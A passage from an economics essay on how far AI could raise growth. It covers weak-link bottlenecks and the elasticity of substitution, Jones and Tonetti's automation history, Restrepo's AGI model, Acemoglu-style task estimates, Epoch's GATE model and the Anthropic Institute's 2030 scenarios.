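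Very fast research could also become unprofitable. A firm usually needs a patent or a trade secret to earn back the cost of an invention, and neither helps if a rival replaces the invention almost at once. Trammell sees signs of this among AI companies, which spend heavily on models that competitors soon surpass. In a model by Aghion and colleagues, each innovation still needs some human research. Firms stop paying for that research as the time between innovations approaches zero, and growth tapers off. Governments could still fund the research directly.

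## Bottlenecks: when the tasks left to humans limit output

If every invention needs even a little human research, growth can taper off no matter how good machines become. Many economists expect a similar effect across the whole economy, with the tasks machines cannot do limiting the value of the tasks they can do. This is the strongest economic case for modest growth, and it holds even if AI turns out to be very capable.

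Economists call a task that holds back everything around it a weak link or a bottleneck. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings turned brittle in the cold and leaked. Better engines would not have saved it. Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the seals in 1993. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. In another example, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he notes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times as productive.

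### What infinite productivity is worth

The task model assembles output from many tasks, each of which people or machines can do. When σ is below 1 the tasks are complements, so more of one makes up poorly for less of another. Suppose there are two groups of tasks, those that machines are about to take over and all the rest, and call their quantities X₁ and X₂. With σ at 0.5, they produce output Y according to:

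1/Y = a/X₁ + b/X₂

The constants a and b set how much of each group the economy needs. A commute works the same way. If someone spends 20 minutes on a bus and 40 on a train, an infinitely fast bus would save 20 minutes, allowing at most one and a half times as many trips in the same time.

In a competitive market, a/X₁ is the same fraction of the right-hand side as the first group's share of total income. Call this share s. If machines become infinitely productive at these tasks, a/X₁ shrinks to zero and the right-hand side falls to 1−s of its old value. Output therefore rises by a factor of 1/(1−s). Other values of σ put an exponent of (1−σ)/σ on Y, X₁ and X₂, and solving for Y gives the general formula:

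new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this to software, which is about 2 percent of GDP, and to cognitive labour, which they assume earns half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. The table shows how much output would rise in each case, and under Karpathy's guess that pure knowledge work is 10 to 20 percent of the economy.

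| Share of income earned by the automated tasks | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| 10% | 4% | 5% | 11% | 37% |
| 20% | 8% | 10% | 25% | 95% |
| 33% (cognitive labour) | 14% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

These are one-time gains from machines that do the work instantly and for free. With σ at 0.5, output rises by 11 to 25 percent across Karpathy's range. Spread over a decade, that gain would add about 1 to 2 percentage points to annual growth, which would then fall back. With σ at 0.3, it would add half a point to 1 point. Someone who accepts these values of σ can expect extremely capable AI and still forecast growth of 3 or 4 percent.

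However, the formula holds the amount of all other work constant, so it assumes that the accountants and programmers whose work AI takes over do no other work. Suppose instead that they all move to physical work and are as productive there as the people already doing it. If cognitive and physical workers earn the same, this doubles the number of people doing physical work. Automating cognitive labour then raises output by 100 percent instead of 50 when σ is 0.5, and by 48 percent instead of 19 when σ is 0.3, even if capital does not change.

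For Karpathy's range, with a labour share of 0.6 and σ at 0.5, the gain becomes 22 to 50 percent, or 2 to 4 percentage points of growth a year over a decade. Most programmers would be poor electricians at first, so the smaller figures are probably more accurate for the first few years and the larger ones later.

Conversable Economist also reports a more generous calculation by Jones, in which cognitive labour accounts for half of all inputs. Replacing all of it raises GDP by only 19 percent. The formula gives this result when σ is 0.2, but with σ at 0.5 the same change would double GDP.

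### The Baumol effect

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of GDP, while those with slow growth, including many services, expand. If σ is below 1, goods that become cheaper take a smaller share of spending, so the industries that improve fastest have less and less weight in GDP growth.

For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and the economy spends half its income on each of two products. Output of one grows by 10 percent a year, while output of the other stays constant. GDP grows by about 5 percent in the first year. After 20 years, the growing product accounts for only 13 percent of spending, and GDP growth has fallen to 1.2 percent. Aghion and colleagues write that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

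Automation works against this effect. As machines take over more tasks, a larger share of income goes to capital, and as the things machines make become cheaper, that share falls again. Aghion and colleagues show that the two forces can balance. If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, as they do when research is partly automated. In the long run, income per person grows at:

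growth = x/(1−σ)

In their example, capital's share of income settles at about one-third even though machines end up doing almost all tasks. This result fits most of the 20th century, when automation was continuous but growth and the capital share stayed fairly steady.

With σ at 0.3, growth of 2 percent a year requires machines to take over 1.4 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and growth of 20 percent requires 14 percent. Machines would take over half of the remaining tasks in about 50 years at the slower pace and about five years at the faster one. Growth of 20 percent also requires capital to grow by 20 percent a year, which takes better machines or more saving. A weak-link economy can therefore grow very fast, but only if machines take over the weak links about ten times as fast as before.

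### How low is σ?

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5 in their January 2026 draft and lowered it to 0.3 in March. Bayesian Investor's July reply, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), reports a value of 0.2. Automating a third of the economy raises output by 50 percent if σ is 0.5, but by only 11 percent if it is 0.2.

Most of the evidence comes from studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. The January draft put the typical estimate in surveys of this research at about 0.5, while the March draft cites a meta-analysis that favours 0.3. Two recent studies that Jones and Tonetti cite find 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.5. When wages rise, firms can cut back on tasks that need workers or give some of those tasks to machines. These estimates include both responses, but σ in the task model covers only the first, so Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as upper limits.

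They also report that the share of income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, despite an enormous increase in computing power. This is what we would expect if σ is below 1, especially since computers were taking over new tasks in the same years, which should have raised their share. It is good evidence that computing has been a poor substitute for other things, but we can't determine from it whether σ is 0.2 or 0.7.

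Individual jobs seem to have weak links too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI does fewer of the steps in a job when the steps suited to it are scattered among others. AI is also more likely to do a step if it already does the one next to it. Presumably handing work back and forth takes time, so a few human steps in the middle of a job can keep AI out of the steps around them.

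All these estimates come from ordinary changes in prices and technology, but the formula applies them to an infinite change. The CES function holds σ constant however far the economy moves from where it started, and there is little reason to expect σ to stay constant in practice.

σ could be lower for very large changes. Once every patient has a perfect diagnosis, a hospital gains nothing from more diagnosis, however cheap it is. But it could also be higher if people have time to reorganise. With unlimited free diagnosis, doctors could catch diseases earlier, and patients would need fewer operations and less nursing. Cognitive work would then replace physical work that looked essential. Nobody has measured how much of this would happen, and for a third of the economy, the difference between a σ of 0.25 and one of 0.75 is the difference between a gain of 14 percent and one of 238 percent.

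### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti use the task model to measure how much of past growth came from automation. They distinguish between how productive machines are at their tasks, how productive people are at theirs, and everything else that affects output. They take output, capital, labour and the shares of income for US private business from 1950 to 2023 from official statistics. They use similar data for farming, and for the computer, car, retail and software industries from 1987 to 2017.

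The statistics do not record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this. The tool first listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could do and which existed both in 1950 and today. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so each year they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks people still did.

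They also assume that firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labour costs. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. Chess and long division are hard for people, so they are expensive to do by hand and were early candidates for automation.

Switching a task from people to machines does not itself raise productivity. A firm switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so at first its costs barely change. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today is probably only a little better at writing essays without a computer than a graduate was in 1950. They estimate that machines in private business improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

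They then imagine that machines kept improving after 1950 but took over no new tasks. Productivity (TFP) actually grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. Without further automation, at least 87 percent of that growth would have disappeared. In the January draft, which used a higher σ, essentially all of it would have. Better machines would have made the same few things more and more cheaply, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero by 2023 instead of reaching 42 percent.

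This supports the idea that automation kept growth going without raising the growth rate, which the flat growth record alone cannot show.

The exact percentage is much less certain. It is 57 percent when σ is 0.1 and 134 percent when σ is 0.5. The second figure implies that productivity would have fallen. In January, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results and warned that the numbers could change. If machines took over tasks at only half the rate ChatGPT reported, their minimum advantage over people would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The data would then no longer show that stopping automation in 1950 would have reduced growth much.

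ChatGPT's lists also leave out work that did not exist in 1950, such as repairing computers. Jones and Tonetti handle this by treating new kinds of work as new ways of doing old tasks. But if people have mostly moved into new tasks, machines have taken over less than 81 percent of today's work.

### Three possible futures

Jones and Tonetti model the future with automation that leads to further automation. Output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. In their baseline, AI continues the historical pattern of automation.

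Growth speeds up very slowly. In the January draft, output per person is 4 percent above its old trend by 2040 and 19 percent above by 2060. The figures are 3 and 13 percent in the March draft, and 4 and 15 percent in Jones's slides from May. A 13 percent gain over 40 years adds an average of only 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, so most people alive today would find it hard to tell this future from the one Karpathy predicts.

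What happens later depends on the last few tasks.

| The last tasks | Capital's share of income | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| People always do 3 percent of tasks | Falls towards zero | Falls to about 0.5% a year |
| People's share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | About 36% | Rises to about 19% a year |
| Machines eventually do everything | Rises to 100% | Rises without limit |

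If people always do some of the tasks, the machine-made part of output eventually becomes so abundant that more of it is worth almost nothing. Output can then grow only as fast as people get better at their tasks, a rate Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. Even so, the economy ends up much richer. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that earn 95 percent of income, output would be 3.6 times as high with σ at 0.3, and 20 times as high with σ at 0.5.

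In the middle case, a paper that makes the argument for slow growth arrives at 19 percent a year, close to Patel's forecast. This figure comes from a version of the condition that decides whether automated research speeds up growth:

growth = Φn/(1−Φ)

Here n is population growth, which they set at 1 percent, and Φ measures how strongly each improvement in technology leads to further improvements. Their Φ is 0.95, so growth is 0.0095/0.05, or 19 percent. The result is very sensitive to Φ. If Φ were 0.9, growth would be 9 percent, and at 1 or above it would explode, as it did under the assumptions in the January draft. Since Φ is calculated from ChatGPT's automation rates and an uncertain σ, the 19 percent estimate deserves little weight.

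In this baseline, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years. If Jones and Tonetti are right about the pace of automation, we will not be able to tell from growth statistics in our lifetimes which path we are on.

In their second set of simulations, they assume that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. In the March draft, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In the May slides, the figure for 2040 is 13 percent. The simulation starts from growth of more than 4 percent in 2020, about twice the usual rate, so its dates are too early. Still, it shows that weak links slow growth only as long as machines are slow to take them over.

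Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in the January model is specific to AI. The model has no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, and no separate feedback loop for AI software. It also assumes that new ideas improve machines equally at all tasks, whereas researchers would have a strong financial incentive to concentrate on the bottlenecks.

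The last objection is weaker than it looks, because firms already earned more by automating expensive tasks than cheap ones throughout the period Jones and Tonetti studied, and machines still took over less than 2 percent of the remaining tasks a year. Coey's point about digital workers is stronger. A machine that can learn many jobs could take over hundreds of tasks at once, and past data don't include any such machine.

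### When no task needs a person

AGI in the full sense leaves no human bottleneck, so Cunningham holds that an economy that still has one has not reached AGI. Cunningham thinks Jones and Tonetti predict modest growth because they expect AGI to be decades away, and wants to know why they are confident of that timeline. On this reading, weak links explain why AGI may take a long time to arrive, but they do not show that growth would stay modest once it arrived.

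In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Restrepo (2025) works out what happens in the long run when computers can do all work, using machines for the physical part. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that output cannot keep growing unless there is more of that work or its price rises without limit. Other work is accessory, meaning that output can keep growing without either. Restrepo's examples of bottlenecks include producing food and energy and maintaining infrastructure. Arts and crafts, fine dining and perhaps academic economics might be accessory.

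As computing power grows, the economy automates all bottleneck work. If it left even one bottleneck to a fixed number of people, everything else would pile up behind them, and moving some computing power to that task would raise output. Accessory work may stay with people, because the computers are worth more elsewhere. Output then becomes approximately:

Y = A(Q + H)

Q is the available computing power, together with the energy and machinery it needs. H is the computing power needed to replace what people do, and A is output per unit of computing. The contributions of people and computers are now added instead of multiplied, so a shortage of people no longer limits growth. Output grows as fast as Q, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

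An hour's work can't earn more than the cost of the computing that could replace it. If that computing costs $5, the hour earns at most $5, however rich the economy becomes. Wages stop rising with growth, but Restrepo finds that total wages are still higher than they were before AGI. If they were lower, some workers could leave, set up an economy without AGI and earn what they used to.

This argument fails if the workers who leave also need land or other scarce resources that the AGI economy is using. For example, workers in Korinek and Suh's model need capital and must compete for it with the machines that replace people, and automation at first cuts wages by almost two-thirds.

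Restrepo also rules out an explosion, largely by assuming that computing power grows at a fixed rate regardless of output. If computers also do research, output grows at (1 + r) times that rate, where r is the return to research. With computing growing by 30 percent a year and r at one-third, output grows by 40 percent a year. If a richer economy built computers faster, the growth rate could keep rising. The model therefore removes the human bottleneck but does not establish how fast output would grow.

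The economy also has to build enough computers first. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain, and a 2023 estimate of about 10²¹ for all the world's computers. Matching the 165 million workers in the United States would take between 1,650 and 165,000 times that worldwide total. If computing power doubled every ten months, this would take 9 to 14 years from 2023. Restrepo expects that during such a shortage the transition would be gradual and total wages would not fall.

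The transition is rougher if computers are plentiful and automation is limited by knowledge of how to automate each task. People in some occupations suddenly lose much of their pay, while those whose work is automated last earn a large but temporary premium, like the one Patel described for the last 1 percent of a job. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) likewise finds that partial automation can raise labour income, because it makes the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. High wages for the people who do the last tasks would therefore be a sign that bottlenecks are limiting growth.

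### Physical work

With Cognitive AGI, people would still do the physical work. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor thinks almost all of the disagreement with Jones is about when robots will be able to do general labour as well as a typical person. According to the post, software is no longer the main obstacle to such robots, and the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering.

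Much of the evidence for this is AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks, which the post assumes will carry over to physical ones. Self-driving cars are a reason for caution. Jones points out that they have taken more than 20 years since the US government's 2005 race for driverless cars, and driving is a single task. But driving mistakes can kill people, so warehouse robots may be easier to deploy.

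Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is right for weak links that investment can remove, such as a shortage of robots. But if the scarce input is something the economy cannot build more of, a low σ will hold back output just as it did when labour was scarce.

The need for human physical work could slow growth a little or a lot, depending on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between physical and cognitive work. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes Restrepo's model so that computers can never do some essential physical tasks. If σ is 1 and physical and cognitive work each earn half of income, workers keep half of all income forever. Output can still grow by about 10 percent a year if computing power grows by about 20 percent, even though the number of workers is fixed. If σ is 0.5, output in the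 same economy could never more than double. Double-digit growth is therefore possible with a permanent human bottleneck, but only if σ is much higher than Jones and Tonetti think.

Bara also gives an example in which computers can eventually do physical work, but an hour of it takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work. If computing power grows by 22 percent a year, computers can take over all cognitive work after about 12 years and all physical work after 92. The figures are only illustrative, and the assumed growth in computing is slow. If computing power doubled every ten months, computers could take over all cognitive work after 3 years and all physical work after 22.

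### Work that customers want people to do

Some work might stay with people even if machines could do it better. Parents may want a human teacher for their children, and sports fans may prefer to watch human runners even if robots are faster. More capable AI would still not be human, so this preference could remain a bottleneck after AGI.

Restrepo doubts that many preferences for human providers would last. An AI therapist could be available at any hour, know the patient perfectly and draw on the methods of the best therapists. Few parents would refuse a sick child the best available treatment because it lacked a human touch. Cunningham adds that people have been moving away from personal service for 200 years. They used to go to local furniture-makers and musicians, and now they order furniture from a catalogue and listen to recordings.

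These are good reasons to expect the human share of spending to be small, but with a low σ even a small initial share eventually limits growth. Suppose people spend 10 percent of their income on services they want only from other people, σ between these services and everything else is 0.5, and the supply of human services never grows. If machines double the output of everything else every year, GDP grows by 82 percent in the first year, 12 percent in the sixth and 3 percent in the eighth, by which time people spend nearly all their income on human services.

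However, GDP is by then almost ten times its original level, so a preference of this size would end explosive growth but not prevent it. The total gain would stay modest only if people preferred human providers across a much larger part of the economy. If people already spent half their income on services they would accept only from other people, output could at most double.

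## Models that put numbers on AI's effect

A bottleneck limits how much output can eventually gain from AI. To forecast growth in a particular decade, economists also need to know how many tasks machines will take over by then and how much they will lower the cost of those tasks. Estimates range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to growth of 30 percent or more. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists estimates of 0.25 to 0.6 percent by economists at the OECD, 0.29 percent by a group at the European Central Bank and 30 percent by the research group Epoch AI.

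### The share of tasks times the cost saving

Many of the low estimates use a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose firms spend 2 percent of GDP on bookkeeping, and new software cuts the cost by a quarter. Firms can then keep the same books with fewer people and machines, and the ones they no longer need used to cost 0.5 percent of GDP. Since pay in a competitive market matches what people and machines add to output, they add about 0.5 percent to GDP when they move to other work. In general:

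TFP gain ≈ share of GDP spent on the affected tasks × cost saving on those tasks

The elasticity of substitution, σ, does not appear in this formula. A small saving hardly changes how people divide their spending between tasks, so it makes little difference how well one task substitutes for another. With large savings, the formula is only approximate and σ matters.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, applied the theorem to AI. He argued that it holds so long as AI works by making individual tasks cheaper. His estimate for the next ten years multiplies four numbers:

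1. AI could substantially speed up tasks that account for about 20 percent of GDP.
2. Using AI will be profitable for 23 percent of these tasks. This figure comes from a study of computer vision, which compared the cost of AI systems with the labour costs they would save.
3. Where firms do use AI, they save 27 percent of labour costs. This is the average of two experiments, in which AI made customer service workers 14 percent more productive and analysts 40 percent more productive.
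4. Labour makes up 53.5 percent of the cost of these tasks.

The first two numbers imply that AI affects 4.6 percent of the economy. The full product is:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

TFP therefore rises by about 0.7 percent in ten years, or 0.066 percentage points a year. Some writers give the annual figure as 0.06, as *Contra Acemoglu on AI* does, and others round it to 0.07. Higher productivity also leads to more investment in capital. With a capital share of 0.4, the Solow model's multiplier turns the TFP gain into a GDP gain of about 1.1 percent over the decade.

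Aghion and Bunel (*AI and Growth*, 2024) used the same formula and got a result ten times as large. They assumed that AI could affect 60 percent of tasks, a figure from a study of the abilities that jobs require. They raised the share of those tasks for which using AI would be profitable to 50 percent because computing costs had been falling by about 22 percent a year. At that pace, the computer vision study implies that AI will be worth using for about half of those tasks within a decade.

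They also raised the cost saving to 40 percent. For customer service, they used the gain after a few months, about 25 percent, instead of the gain in the first month. They included an experiment in which programmers gained 56 percent, which Acemoglu had left out because the programmers did a single, very narrow task.

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the two groups of inputs side by side:

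| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Part of this where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain in ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | about 10 |

The gap comes from moderate disagreements over several inputs, which the formula multiplies into a large difference. If Acemoglu had changed only the first number to 60 percent, his estimate would have been 0.2 points a year. Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 points, depending on which studies they use.

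Aghion and Bunel's largest change is the hardest to defend. The study behind their 60 percent measures a share of tasks, and they assume the share of GDP is similar. AI may also have many of the abilities a job requires and still be unable to do the job. Their change to the profitable share is easier to defend, because Acemoglu's 23 percent assumes that using AI won't get cheaper over ten years.

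Other economists have used versions of this approach and mostly get results between these two. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI's contribution will peak at 0.2 points in 2032 and then fade, leaving GDP 1.5 percent higher by 2035 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) covers 65 US industries and estimates gains of up to 0.9 points a year. The highest estimate in this group is Anthropic's, which is based on data about how people use its model Claude. *AI Economics* (2026) reports it as 0.7 to 1.8 points a year.

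Aghion and Bunel checked their estimate against history. Annual growth in output per hour rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe when factories switched to electricity, and by 0.8 percentage points in the United States during the computer boom. If AI has a similar effect, it will raise annual growth by about 1 percentage point for a decade or so, and growth will then fall back. Karpathy also reasons from earlier technologies, but he concludes that growth will not rise.

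Aghion and Bunel leave out AI's effect on research, so Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel call 0.68 points a lower bound in *Ignore the doomsayers*. However, Aghion and Bunel's 2024 paper gives a reason why the estimate could be too high. A few large technology firms already control much of the data and computing power that AI needs, and could keep new competitors out.

### Which inputs are out of date

Acemoglu's 20 percent now looks too low for a decade. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of the share of working time that goes to tasks for which people already make significant use of Claude. That share was 14 percent in late 2025, even though the measure excludes all other AI models and gives only half weight to tasks where Claude only assists.

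Actual use is much lower, because people use AI for only some instances of these tasks. A lawyer may review one contract with Claude and the next ten without it. Korinek and colleagues assume that people used AI for about 10 percent of instances in mid-2026, partly because a Census Bureau survey found that 18 percent of firms were using it in late 2025. On that assumption, AI was involved in about 1.4 percent of all work, a little under a third of the 4.6 percent Acemoglu expected after ten years. The evidence on use does not yet contradict his total, but it suggests the total will be too low if use keeps spreading.

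The 27 percent saving has held up better. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) reviews trials in writing, customer support, programming, accounting, law and translation, in which AI cut the time people needed by 15 to more than 50 percent. But many of the best-known trials tested AI as an assistant, so they are weak evidence about the savings when people give the model a task to carry out itself. Korinek and colleagues report that people do this in about half of conversations on Claude's website and three-quarters of use through its programming interface.

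Even with updated inputs, the formula would not be a model of AGI. Suppose AI could do every task, using it were always profitable, and it cut labour costs to zero. With the labour share Aghion and Bunel use, the formula would then give its highest possible result, a TFP gain of 57 percent in ten years, or 4.6 percent a year.

The formula has this ceiling because it counts only the savings on work that people already do. It leaves out the additional work that billions of AI workers could do, which drives growth in Cunningham's calculation and in most other models of AGI. Acemoglu's estimate is evidence about AI that helps with a limited set of office tasks, but it is almost no evidence about AI that could do all office tasks, let alone physical work.

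### GATE: from computing power to growth

*GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI, starts from computing power and works towards GDP. It has three parts.

The first part tracks investment. The economy spends money on chips, chip factories and data centres, and on research that makes hardware and software more efficient. This research has diminishing returns, and chips cost more when their supply is expanded very quickly.

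The second part describes how computing power automates tasks. Developers use some of it to train AI. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adds the same number of percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do, until AI can do them all. The rest runs "digital workers", which do the tasks AI has learned.

The third part is a Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A T^(1−α−μ) K^α F^μ

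T combines the work done on all tasks, and K is ordinary capital. F is a fixed supply of land and other natural resources, with its own exponent μ. On tasks AI can do, the work of digital workers is added to the work of people. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is about 0.6, so the tasks AI cannot do are bottlenecks. Total factor productivity, A, stays constant.

Each year, an imaginary planner divides the economy's output between consumption and investment in chips, research and ordinary capital, aiming to make households as well off as possible over time. As AI takes over more tasks, output rises, and the planner can invest more in AI. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper, says this turns labour into something an economy can accumulate.

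In a standard run, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, according to Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*. This is surprising for a model with bottlenecks, but a short calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose digital workers are so plentiful that the automated tasks no longer limit output, and that the people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks. If AI can do a fraction f of all tasks, T rises by a factor of:

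(1/(1−f))^(1/(1−σ))

If f is 30 percent and σ is 0.6, T rises to about 2.5 times its old level. If σ were 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, T would rise to only 1.7 times its old level.

This raises output only once, so fast growth in GATE depends on AI continuing to take over more tasks. When f is around 30 percent, each additional percentage point raises T by 3.6 percent. With labour's exponent at 0.6, output rises by about 2 percent immediately, or by up to 3.6 percent if capital grows at the same rate as output. For output to grow by 20 percent a year, AI must take over roughly 5 to 8 percent of all tasks every year. That is about ten times the average pace that Jones and Tonetti estimate for US private business since 1950.

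Growth figures cited from GATE sometimes seem to contradict one another because Potlogea and Ho describe two different runs. The second adds three assumptions to the standard run, all of which slow growth: AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research and so invest less; investors think there is a 50 percent chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks; and workers who lose their tasks to AI never move to other tasks.

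| Run | Share of tasks AI can do | Growth of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30% | can exceed 20% a year |
| Standard | 50 to 70% | over 30% a year |
| With three brakes | 40% | 12% a year |
| With three brakes | close to 100% | over 30% a year |

Growth can therefore be slower with 40 percent of tasks automated than with 30 percent, because the 40 percent figure comes from the run with brakes. With the last brake, which keeps displaced workers from helping with the remaining tasks, automating 40 percent of tasks can raise T to at most 2.2 times its old level, compared with 3.7 times without it.

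In GATE, a task also counts as automated once AI can do it. The model has no separate delay for firms to learn to use AI and reorganise, so 30 percent of tasks may be automated in GATE years before that happens in practice.

Epoch AI, which built GATE, says the model is more reliable for general patterns than for quantities and that its numbers are not Epoch's forecasts. Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, consider the standard run's 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

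The clearest warning sign is that, in the standard run, the planner would have spent about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, roughly a quarter of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest real plans, came to $500 billion. The planner spends so much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, which makes reaching full automation sooner extremely valuable. Even with the first two brakes, Potlogea and Ho get initial investment of 15 percent of world output, and they are not sure why it remains so far above the real figure.

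GATE's fast growth comes from fast automation, which is partly a result of this investment. An economy that invested far less would reach the same level of automation later and probably grow more slowly until then.

The model also assumes that AI can do physical work without robots, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Its digital workers are therefore AGI in the full sense, but they cost too little because the model leaves out the robots they would need. Holding TFP constant has the opposite effect, slowing growth by excluding any benefit from AI that does research in medicine, energy or materials. Potlogea and Ho conclude that people shouldn't be confident either way about explosive growth, which seems about as strong a conclusion as the model can support.

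### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* in September 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, although the paper says its conclusions are its authors' and not necessarily the company's. Two of the authors, Anton Korinek and Charles Jones, have reached quite different conclusions about growth in their other work.

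The model covers the United States up to 2030. It divides workers into those in cognitive occupations, such as managers, professionals, salespeople and office workers, and everyone else. AI can affect only the work of the first group, which makes up 62 percent of employment. The main inputs are the share of tasks AI affects, how often people use it for them and how much it lowers the cost. In the middle scenario, called "substantial change", the gain in TFP by 2030 is roughly:

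0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

The first number is the labour share. AI affects 30 percent of the work people do, and people use it for 40 percent of that work, so AI plays a part in 12 percent of all work. The last number, 0.45, is the fall in the logarithm of cost, which means that costs fall by 36 percent, since e^(−0.45) is 0.64.

This is the same kind of product as Acemoglu's, but Korinek and colleagues also estimate the effects on capital, wages and jobs. The table gives their main assumptions and results.

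| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of this for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Part of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated one | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| TFP in 2030, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
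| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income in 2030 | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment in 2030 | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate. In both, AI affects about the same amount of work, saves about as much on it, and raises TFP by 0.7 percent, but the modest scenario reaches that gain in six years instead of Acemoglu's ten. Growth of 2.4 percent would also fit Karpathy's forecast quite well.

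In the substantial scenario, the 3 percent gain in TFP becomes a GDP gain of more than 8 percent, because the capital stock grows to be 14 percent larger than without AI. With a capital share of 0.4, the extra capital adds about 5 percent to output. Part of it is the investment that usually follows higher productivity. The rest comes from automation, since firms that shift tasks from people to machines need more machines to produce the same output.

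In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent because AI spreads very fast just before 2030. Under the paper's formulas, AI's share of all work rises from 17 percent at the start of 2029 to 30 percent a year later. If the same curves continued, the share would rise by another 12 percentage points in 2030, 9 in 2031 and 5 in 2032, as AI ran out of cognitive work to take over. Growth therefore could not stay at 15 percent for long unless AI also took over physical work or made research much faster.

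Owners of capital receive almost the entire gain in this scenario. The economy becomes 32 percent larger than it would have been without AI, but the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent, so workers as a group earn about the same total. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been, and wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher because those workers have become relatively scarce.

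The results depend heavily on how quickly the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in the price of renting it. They admit that five years of normal saving would produce less, but argue that investors worldwide can finance data centres and builders can finish them in a year or two. If capital responds only a third as strongly, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 percent higher instead of 32, and the average wage falls by 9 percent instead of rising by 10. If the economy can get any amount of capital without paying more for it, GDP is 43 percent higher.

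AI's effect on research hardly matters in any of the scenarios. The return to research in the model, r, is 0.35, close to the estimate of one-third for the whole economy. AI helps research only by making the economy richer, which increases research budgets. By 2030 the stock of ideas is 0.6 percent higher in the extreme scenario than without AI.

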